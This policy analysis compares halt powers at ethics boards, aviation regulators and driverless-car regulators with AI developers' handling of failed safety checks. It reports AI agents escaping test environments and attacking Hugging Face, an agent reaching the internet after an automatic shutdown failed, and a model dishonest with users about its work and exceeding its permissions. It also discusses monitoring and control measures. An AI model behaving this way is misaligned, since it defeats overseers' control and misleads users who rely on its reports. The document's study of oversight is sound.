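The board acted quickly on the death, but its earlier oversight had been poor. In another of the same researcher's studies, it had asked him to add the withdrawal of medication to both the study plan and the consent form. He added it only to the plan, but the board approved the form anyway, then approved it again several times. According to the FDA's warning letter, *New York State Psychiatric Institute IRB* (2024), the board also did not tell the agency about the death or about a suspension it ordered in July 2022. Its staff had left that to the researchers.

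### How often anyone checks the boards

OHRP completed 88 inspections from 2010 to 2021, about seven a year, and none in 2021. At that rate it would need more than 200 years to visit each of the 1,641 organisations it oversees. Only 29 of the 88 inspections were routine, and OHRP found that a board had broken the rules in about half of those. The FDA inspects far more often, about 133 times a year on average, but GAO describes the FDA's inspections as narrower. The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections.

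GAO found that both agencies had checked whether boards follow the regulations but had never assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure that protection. It made four recommendations, including that the agencies regularly assess whether they inspect enough boards, and lists all four as still open.

Researchers can also choose their reviewer. In 2009 GAO reported that its undercover investigators had sent a plan to test a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, which review studies for outside clients. One board approved the plan and later closed. Independent boards' share of reviews of certain drug studies rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Some policymakers worry that these boards have a financial reason to review more studies, possibly less carefully.

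The regulator's power also depends on its staff. In a news article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a former head of OHRP's compliance division estimated that the New York case took up 60–70% of her team's time. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reported that the government dismissed OHRP's director in July 2025 after six months in the job. When OHRP closed the New York case in April of that year, it planned a follow-up visit only "resources permitting", according to HHS.

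The legal power still has some value, since both halts covered far more than the study that caused the alarm, but both came after a death. A right to stop work prevents little harm if the people who hold it learn about problems only from those they supervise.

### Advising, delaying and stopping at AI developers

People inside an AI company can have three different powers over a model that has failed a check. Someone who can advise can recommend a halt, which the decision-maker may refuse. Someone who can delay can pause the work until a question is answered or another test is run. Someone who can stop the work can keep it halted until they are satisfied.

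OpenAI divides these powers among several groups. Its Safety Advisory Group can only advise the chief executive. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms under the *Preparedness Framework*. The 30-minute rule for urgent alerts gives the safety, security and research teams a power to delay.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and oversees the process. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, in a statement on OpenAI's restructuring, described the committee as having authority to require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. How useful this power is depends on whether bad results reach the directors in time. The New York ethics board also had the power to stop a study, but nobody had described the study's most dangerous step to it.

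At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report only when the decision relies heavily on a comparison with rivals. The Trust also has indirect power because it elects a majority of the board, according to an October 2026 Fortune article on Anthropic's plan to go public. But replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release and would be an extreme response to one failed test.

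G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board that reviews risk assessments and escalation decisions for all its frontier models. According to the company's *Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), the members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. A lawyer and a risk manager may be less attached to a launch date than the people who built the model, but all four members work for the company.

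| Who | Power after a failed check | Can managers go ahead anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board (IRB) | Stop a study | No |
| OHRP | Stop federally supported research at an institution | No |
| Drug trial monitoring committee | Advise | Yes, the sponsor decides |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | Yes, the chief executive decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Stop a release | No |
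| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Stop development or release | They are the managers who decide |
| Outside evaluators | Advise, and usually publish | Yes |

A company could easily write the ethics boards' one-way veto into its policy. The chief executive could refuse to release a model that the safety group had cleared, but could not release one that it had rejected. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines come close to this for training, since any of the senior reviewers could veto a run.

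There are good objections to giving a safety group a veto. The group may be too cautious, because reviewers get blamed for a disaster but seldom for delaying a useful product. The chief executive could also appoint people who never use the veto. Colleagues may share more with a group that can only advise, because they have less to lose by showing it an ambiguous result. A veto that expires unless the board of directors confirms it within, say, two weeks would answer part of the objection about caution. The safety group would have a strong power to delay a launch, but only the directors, who are less involved in the launch, could stop it.

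A veto doesn't help if employees are afraid to pass on what they find. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI fired the three in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The researchers disputed that account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. One said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. The case could therefore discourage other employees from raising concerns, even though OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

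### Outside evaluators can report but not stop

Unlike employees, outside evaluators are independent of the launch, but they generally cannot stop it. METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is a good example of what they can do instead.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer doesn't want, was low. METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods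 would detect the risk if it were higher.

Anthropic passed this check if it only had to be right that the risk was low, but failed if it had to show this with evidence that would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. The second standard is better for models that are improving quickly, because an argument that relies on a model's limited ability gets weaker with each new model.

Anthropic's policy does not require the company to halt after such a verdict or to get an outside reviewer's agreement before continuing. Anthropic can answer the criticism in its next Risk Report, due within six months, but it could also publish another weak argument and continue.

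This was also METR's second such verdict in six months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about models that automate research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same part of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, so METR's opinion does not trigger anything.

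### The access agreements of late 2026

The terms METR works under have changed. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR reports that it did not change its conclusions.

Under the new terms Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, six METR staff get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and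 ask them to delay publication.

This should reduce the problem that OHRP had with Hopkins, whose written procedures looked better than its practice. But evaluators who see more confidential information also have more to leave out of their reports. METR had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That right is valuable because it at least lets readers know when they are relying on METR's word.

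Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The two have similar access, but a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR's staff can only publish and hope that the company, its board or a government responds.

Giving evaluators a veto would also have drawbacks. METR, for example, is a private nonprofit, and nobody elected it to decide which products people may use. A company that chooses its own evaluators could replace a strict one with a lenient one, just as a researcher can switch to a more lenient independent ethics board. And evaluators may write more bluntly when their findings don't automatically stop a launch.

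A weaker rule would avoid most of these problems. If an evaluator concludes that a developer's evidence is inadequate, the developer could have 30 days to supply better evidence or publish a waiver signed by a named executive and approved by its board. Until it did one of these, the developer would not give the model to more users or give it more access to the company's own systems. The evaluator could delay expansion, but the company would still make the final decision and would have to do so publicly.

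## Halting and restarting, with the example of aircraft groundings

Someone who has the power to stop a project still has to decide how much of it to stop, how quickly, and what would justify restarting it. Aviation regulators make these decisions regularly and publish their orders, so outsiders can compare what the regulators knew with what they did. Governments have also begun to halt driverless cars, which are one kind of AI system.

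### Directives and grounding orders

An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order to deal with a fault in a type of aircraft. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, even if none has crashed.

Each directive lists the aircraft it covers and the inspections, limits or repairs it requires. An operator that hasn't met these requirements breaks the law every time it flies the aircraft, even if it has modified the affected part. It can propose a different repair or a later deadline if that would be acceptably safe, but it must wait for the FAA's approval.

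The deadline determines how disruptive a directive is. Some allow months of normal flying before the work is due. Others require the work before the next flight, which grounds each aircraft until its owner has done it.

In an emergency, the FAA can also issue an order that takes effect immediately, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) covered every MAX in US territory and every MAX that a US airline flew elsewhere. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but could not take off again. The order listed no repairs, because investigators hadn't yet established the cause of the crashes. It would stay in force until the FAA decided the emergency no longer required it.

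The order still let the FAA permit non-passenger flights to storage or repair bases, and test flights of design changes. A halt on an AI model needs a similar exception, because the developer can't test a repair without running the model.

### The first 737 MAX crash and the risk estimate

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS, which Boeing had not told pilots about, repeatedly pushed the nose down.

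The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) gave airlines three days to add flight manual instructions for pilots to follow if the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA estimated that this would take an hour and cost $85 per aircraft. It called the directive an interim action, and Boeing began to redesign the software.

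In December, FAA staff estimated how many fatal crashes would happen if pilots had the new instructions but nobody fixed MCAS. The estimate was more than 15 crashes, with over 2,900 deaths, over the fleet's 30-year life, according to the *Final Committee Report* by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff. FAA staff assumed that the fleet would have 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake.

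An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate on 11 December, and the MAX stayed in service. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the first and second crashes.

One argument for waiting was that the FAA expected a software fix by July 2019, and most of the predicted crashes would have happened long after that. The estimate implies roughly one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of flying (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). About 400 aircraft flying for seven months would total about 233 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2%.

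That figure depended heavily on the assumption about pilots. If half of them, instead of 1%, had failed to respond correctly, the risk would have been 50 times as high, and the FAA should have expected about one crash before July. Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to react to the fault in a simulator, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and described the result as catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

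Boeing had also handled an earlier failed check by itself. In August 2017 it discovered that an alert meant to show when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed worked on fewer than 20% of MAX aircraft. An internal review concluded that this didn't affect safety, and Boeing put off the repair until 2020 without telling the FAA or the airlines. The FAA later confirmed that the alert had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design.

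The committee could not establish which of the FAA's senior leaders knew about the December estimate. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he wasn't familiar with the details, but he confirmed that the FAA had decided the software changes could wait. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had followed its usual process, according to a summary by HSToday, a security news site. The process gave engineers wide discretion, and the FAA hadn't updated the order governing it in over a decade.

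A forecast of 15 crashes could therefore pass through a review without anyone having to decide whether to ground the aircraft. An escalation rule could have required the forecast and its main assumptions to go to the official with the power to ground it, and the official to decide in writing within a few days. The official might still have let the MAX fly, but would have had to defend the assumption about pilots.

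### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Most of the world grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

| Date (Washington time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX; the FAA issues a notice that it may keep flying |
| By 12 March | Regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore have grounded it |
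| 12 March, 3:00 pm | The EU's suspension takes effect |
| 12 March, 6:10 pm | The FAA announces that it sees "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" |
| 13 March | Canada bans the MAX from its airspace |
| 13 March, 3:00 pm | The FAA grounds the MAX |

American, Southwest and United were the last airlines still flying the Boeing 737 MAX, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019). Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) described the grounding order as a retreat from the FAA's earlier strategy of reaffirming that the aircraft was safe.

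The regulators disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. The European aviation agency's directive, *Suspension of Flight Operations* (EASA, 2019), suspended flights of every MAX while investigators were still looking for the exact causes of the crashes. The FAA wanted data linking the crashes before it would act.

Wallace, in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation*, reports the inspector general's finding that engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing had recommended a grounding before the agency ordered one, because the two crashes looked similar. One engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. The engineer lacked the detailed flight data to finish it, and managers never reviewed it. Other data at the time suggested that the crashes had different causes.

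On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths. Wreckage showed that the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps were up, the position in which MCAS can activate. Bahrami told the committee that he went straight to the acting administrator's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet".

A few days on the ground can do far less damage than another crash, although an unnecessary grounding strands passengers and costs airlines money. Drug trials often deal with the same imbalance by requiring less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. Insisting on good data usually serves aviation well, but the FAA could have grounded the MAX provisionally on 11 March and lifted the order if the flight data showed that the crashes were unrelated. The inspector general later recommended that the agency document how it makes such decisions, and the FAA agreed.

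### What it took to fly again

The grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing now had to show that the MAX was safe, and the FAA itself determined whether the changes met the rules, work it might otherwise have delegated to Boeing.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the main checks. Crews from four airlines tried out the redesigned system in December 2019. The FAA audited the software twice and flew certification tests with Boeing. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU helped evaluate the pilot training. A separate board reviewed Boeing's repairs. Its members included experts from NASA, the US Air Force and parts of the FAA that had no role in approving the original design. The FAA addressed all the board's recommendations for the return to service before lifting the grounding order.

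The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required several changes before any existing US aircraft could carry passengers again:

- New software that uses both sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can activate only once per event, and never so strongly that the pilot can't counter it with the control column.
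- A working alert for disagreement between the sensors.
- New instructions for pilots and greater separation between certain wires.
- A sensor test and a test flight for each aircraft.

Pilots also had to train in a full flight simulator. The FAA received about 230 public submissions on its proposal and corrected two checklists after considering the submissions and the pilot evaluations. Some critics, including families of people who died in the Ethiopian crash, wanted the FAA to require at least three sources of sensor data. The agency replied that the aircraft could fly and land safely with MCAS switched off, so the system didn't need a further backup.

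The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. For the existing US fleet, however, this took effect only when the new directive did, so each aircraft still had to be repaired before it could fly. The agency also inspected every newly built MAX individually.

The long halt revealed other faults. Boeing found debris such as rags and tools in the fuel tanks and other spaces of about half the undelivered aircraft it inspected. Some wires were too close together, and the FAA refused Boeing's request to leave them in place. A restart rule limited to the fault that caused the crashes would have let the aircraft return to service with these problems. An AI developer that halts a model after one safeguard fails should likewise look for related weaknesses before restarting the model.

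### Faster and narrower groundings

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours, and later that month it approved a detailed inspection that each had to pass before flying again. It also refused to let Boeing increase MAX production, which addressed the possibility that the problem lay in the factory and not just in the assembly of one aircraft.

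The FAA also acted before anyone had established why a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft lost an engine and crashed during takeoff from Louisville on 4 November 2025. Four days after the crash, the agency issued an emergency directive banning further MD-11 flights until operators had inspected and repaired their aircraft by a method it approved. It soon extended the ban to the DC-10, an older aircraft with a similar design. UPS retired its MD-11s instead of returning them to service.

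The Airbus A320 order of 28 November 2025 covered a much larger fleet of about 6,000 aircraft. A JetBlue A320 had suddenly lost height on 30 October, and Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. The EU's aviation agency required airlines to fix the problem before their aircraft carried passengers again. For most aircraft this meant reinstalling an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

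Airlines could obey that order over a weekend because they already had a repair that worked. An AI developer could prepare similarly by keeping the previous model and its safeguards ready for use. It could then withdraw a faulty model without cutting customers off, and would have less reason to delay.

### Driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars and can suspend or restrict those permits. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

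The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because it judged that the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver. It paused its driverless service nationwide two days later, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV's complaint about misleading information is also relevant to AI models, because developers supply most of the evidence about their own models. A regulator that can't trust a company's account of one incident has less reason to trust its other test results. Misleading a reviewer should therefore count as a failed check in itself.

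California's restriction on Waymo, a driverless taxi service, was narrower and applied to state freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

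Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from freeways from 11 November. The agency cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. It treated the failure of Waymo's attempted repairs as a reason for a stronger response. Waymo said the construction incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

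The California DMV's freeway ban applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). If it had applied only to commercial service, Waymo might have kept driverless cars on the freeway by calling the trips tests. A halt on an AI model similarly needs to cover internal use as well as public release.

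The DMV has no power outside California, but the same software may have the same fault in Arizona or Texas. Waymo paused freeway driving everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

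Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, and there is a good safety argument for allowing that. The company's own analyses have found that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If that is right, taking them all off the road could cause more injuries than it prevented. But an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave at a construction site, so it doesn't undermine the narrower ban.

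### Scope, speed and proof

The table compares these halts. The time is from the event that prompted each halt to the order itself.

| Halt | Time to order | Scope | Cause known? | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2019 | 3 days after the second crash, 135 after the first | All MAX aircraft | Partly | Redesign, outside review, training, then repairs to each aircraft |
| 737-9, 2024 | Within hours | 171 aircraft | No | Inspection of each aircraft |
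| MD-11, 2025 | 4 days | All MD-11s, later DC-10s | No | Inspection and repair by an approved method |
| A320, 2025 | 29 days | About 6,000 aircraft | Yes | Software or hardware change to each aircraft |
| Cruise, 2023 | 22 days | Driverless operation in California | Partly | DMV's approval |
| Waymo, 2026 | 6 days after the construction incident | Freeways in California | Partly | DMV's approval |

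A narrow halt works when people know where the fault is. California could keep Waymo off freeways because the incidents had happened there, and the FAA could limit the 2024 grounding to aircraft with the same type of panel. When nobody knows the cause, it is safer to halt everything that might share the fault, then lift the halt in stages as evidence comes in. For an AI model, that could mean suspending all use after an unexplained escape from a test environment, then restoring simple chat before the tools that let the model act by itself.

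Stopping quickly on weak evidence is easier to justify when the halt is temporary and someone must review it soon. Otherwise a company may resist even a brief pause for fear that it will last for months. The decision to restart can take longer and should require stronger evidence, ideally from people who didn't approve the system the first time. The Boeing 737 MAX met that standard in 2020, so a developer that restarts a model because its own team has rerun one test is asking for much more trust than Boeing received.

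A halt can also be dangerous. An aircraft is safe once it has landed, but a hospital that relies on an AI system might suddenly have to treat patients without it. The 2019 order let pilots finish their flights, and an order to stop an AI service could similarly give users a few hours to finish urgent work, unless continued use was the main danger.

### Why models are harder to recall

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can stop it faster than a regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft. OpenAI, for instance, could pause some internal work on Astra because it controlled the model. A model is harder to recall once customers run copies on their own machines, although a contract can require them to install updates, and the software can be set to stop working after a certain date.

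Published model weights are much harder to recall than aircraft. Every airliner has a serial number and a registered owner, and it needs an airport, where inspectors can find it. Anyone can copy a file of model weights without telling the developer, and nobody keeps a register of the copies. The developer can take down its download page and ask hosting sites to remove their copies, but copies on private computers will keep working, even if the European Commission uses its power to order a recall.

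Airlines also have more reason to install a fix than some users of AI models do, because their own crews and passengers are on the aircraft. A safeguard against misuse protects other people from the user, so the users it is meant to restrain are the least likely to install a corrected version, and they may have already removed the original. An airworthiness directive still applies to an aircraft whose owner has modified it, but a similar rule for AI models would be very hard to enforce.

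The last reliable chance to halt an open-weights model is before publication, so the developer should have to meet a standard like the one the Boeing 737 MAX met before it returned to service. One way to gather the evidence is to offer the model only through the developer's own servers for several months, fix what goes wrong, and then publish the weights. The drawback is that outside researchers would have to wait to study the model closely, and small companies would depend on the developer for longer. That delay is hard to justify for a model with no dangerous abilities, but much easier to justify for one that the developer might later need to recall.

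## What AI developers did when their checks failed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run their strongest models on their own servers, so they can stop running a model without tracking down copies. All three reported failed checks or early warnings between May 2025 and November 2026. They usually responded in some way, and OpenAI twice did more than its published rules clearly required. But the companies' rules seldom specified how much work should stop, for how long, or what evidence would justify restarting it.

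### Astra, August and September 2026

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, and announced it the next day.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements |
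| 18 August | Reported that many Astra training and testing jobs were still paused, and that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The new requirements included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and better protection of its weights. Work that met them could continue. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new environments first, and began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release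 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI also reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the pause followed this incident and began in late July. The Astra finding did not cause the pause, because OpenAI had not yet reached its conclusion about Astra when the pause began.

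OpenAI's statements made it hard to separate the effects of the incident from those of the Astra finding. On 18 August it gave both as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The hold on the largest run, which was for future versions of Astra, probably had both causes. The only clear effects of the Astra finding were the pause on work below the new security standard, the extra monitoring, and some delay to the release.

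Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, which is a common weakness of capability checks. For the final rating, OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks.

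### Did OpenAI "halt further development"?

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune (2026) wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold, whereas Axios described a requirement to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

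There is a good case that OpenAI broke the rule. It treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, so the halt should have started on 7 August. OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements, and some Astra training and testing continued throughout the month. The framework still had no Critical standard, although OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level.

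OpenAI could first argue in its defence that the framework's milder rules applied until 1 September, because until then it had said only that Astra might be Critical. Under those rules, OpenAI starts work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and must add safeguards during development if it forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level. OpenAI did both in August.

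The defence can also rely on the word "specified". The framework's entry for cybersecurity requires the company to specify "safeguards and security controls standards", which suggests that a written standard is enough. By 18 August OpenAI had defined stricter security requirements and started to apply them. On this reading, it had already met the condition for ending the halt when it confirmed the rating, so the halt would have begun and ended on the same day without stopping anything.

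OpenAI can probably defend what it did under the framework's wording, but only by reading the strictest rule in a way that makes it meaningless. Someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would not have expected OpenAI to restart its largest training run four days before announcing that the model was Critical.

OpenAI had reason to continue some work on Astra, because a complete halt would have stopped the tests that established how dangerous the model was and the work on making it safer. But OpenAI's framework lists no exceptions like those in the FAA's 2019 order on the 737 MAX, so the company had to decide what could continue while it was already under pressure to release the model.

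### The evidence for releasing Astra

The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI published several kinds of evidence that Astra had them.

- **Refusals.** OpenAI tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Staying within limits.** Testers gave the models very hard tasks and planted targets nearby, to see whether a model would attack those instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.
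- **Ordinary work.** In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
- **Restricted access.** At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

Most of this evidence shows that Astra improved on an older model, but Astra was also more capable, so each remaining failure could do more damage. The refusal rate means that 8.5% of the trick requests got past the model's training. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would get past the training at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). Stopping those requests then depended on OpenAI's other safeguards, including filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts, so 59% isn't the chance of a successful attack.

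The perfect result on the planted targets is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the announcement doesn't give the number of tests. Even zero failures in 100 independent tests would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

The larger problem is that OpenAI published these scores without the pass marks. Its framework says the company will set a required level for each safeguard. If OpenAI had published those levels in early August, readers could have checked in September whether Astra met them. Instead, they did not learn that 91.5% was good enough until OpenAI announced that the model was ready.

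The announcement also doesn't name who approved restarting the largest run on 28 August. It says that OpenAI restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but gives little evidence that anyone outside the project had checked this.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

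OpenAI had been planning to launch the model in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes it as better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe.

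Jain's account concerns honesty with users. Some coverage made the problem sound more dramatic. For example, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) said that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Dishonesty with users is still a serious fault in a model that people leave to work alone. If it wrongly reports that it has backed up a company's files, for example, the company may not notice until it needs the backup.

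No published rule clearly required OpenAI to cancel the release. The *Preparedness Framework* comes closest, because it requires a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has High or Critical capabilities and can carry out long tasks by itself. Its examples of evidence against a model include "lying to the user to appease them", but they are only illustrations. The framework also lets OpenAI rely on other protections, such as close monitoring or restricted permissions, when a model's behaviour isn't good enough. And it concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, which a false progress report would rarely lead to.

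The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control and prohibits releasing a model while the remaining risk is too high. It could have applied if OpenAI thought the model's tendency to exceed its permissions might lead to a disaster. Jain gave the simpler explanation that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely. OpenAI had also introduced an alignment test, but passing it was a condition for internal use by staff.

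So OpenAI had a bar, but outsiders don't know where it was or whether anyone wrote it down before the results came in. Jain's two examples suggest one possible rule, that a new model must be at least as honest and as respectful of its limits as the model it replaces. It would be easy to write and fairly easy to test, but it would also need a fixed minimum, because small declines within the margin of error could add up over several releases.

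OpenAI still gave up a finished model that was better at work customers pay for, and chose to concentrate on the safety of future models instead. It lost less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and customers already had a strong product. A company whose only competitive model failed the same test would find it much harder to cancel the release, so a written rule would matter more for that company.

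### The September training stop

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot during a test. It used a service for looking up website addresses, which OpenAI had left available inside the closed environment.

When an OpenAI agent reached the internet during training, the company's monitoring system flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Forkast reports that the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) gives the same figure, but measured from when the agent reached the internet. The agent therefore ran for between two and a quarter and two and a half hours after the alert.

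OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule for urgent alerts a month earlier. The mechanism for carrying out the rule failed, and assuming this alert had the highest priority, staff took four to five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI then went further than the 30-minute rule, which applies only to the activity that set off the alert, and stopped training and internal use of all its most capable models. According to Kahn, OpenAI promised to keep training paused until it had confirmed that the repair worked and done more red teaming. This is a better restart condition than anything in the *Preparedness Framework*, because it requires both a repair and a search for other weaknesses.

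The wider halt made sense because this was the second escape in about two months. Kahn points out that the agent got out after OpenAI had announced security improvements in August, which suggests that those improvements weren't enough. California's regulator reasoned similarly when it barred Waymo from freeways after earlier corrections had failed. However, OpenAI's halt did not extend to its products, and the company launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the same week it announced the halt.

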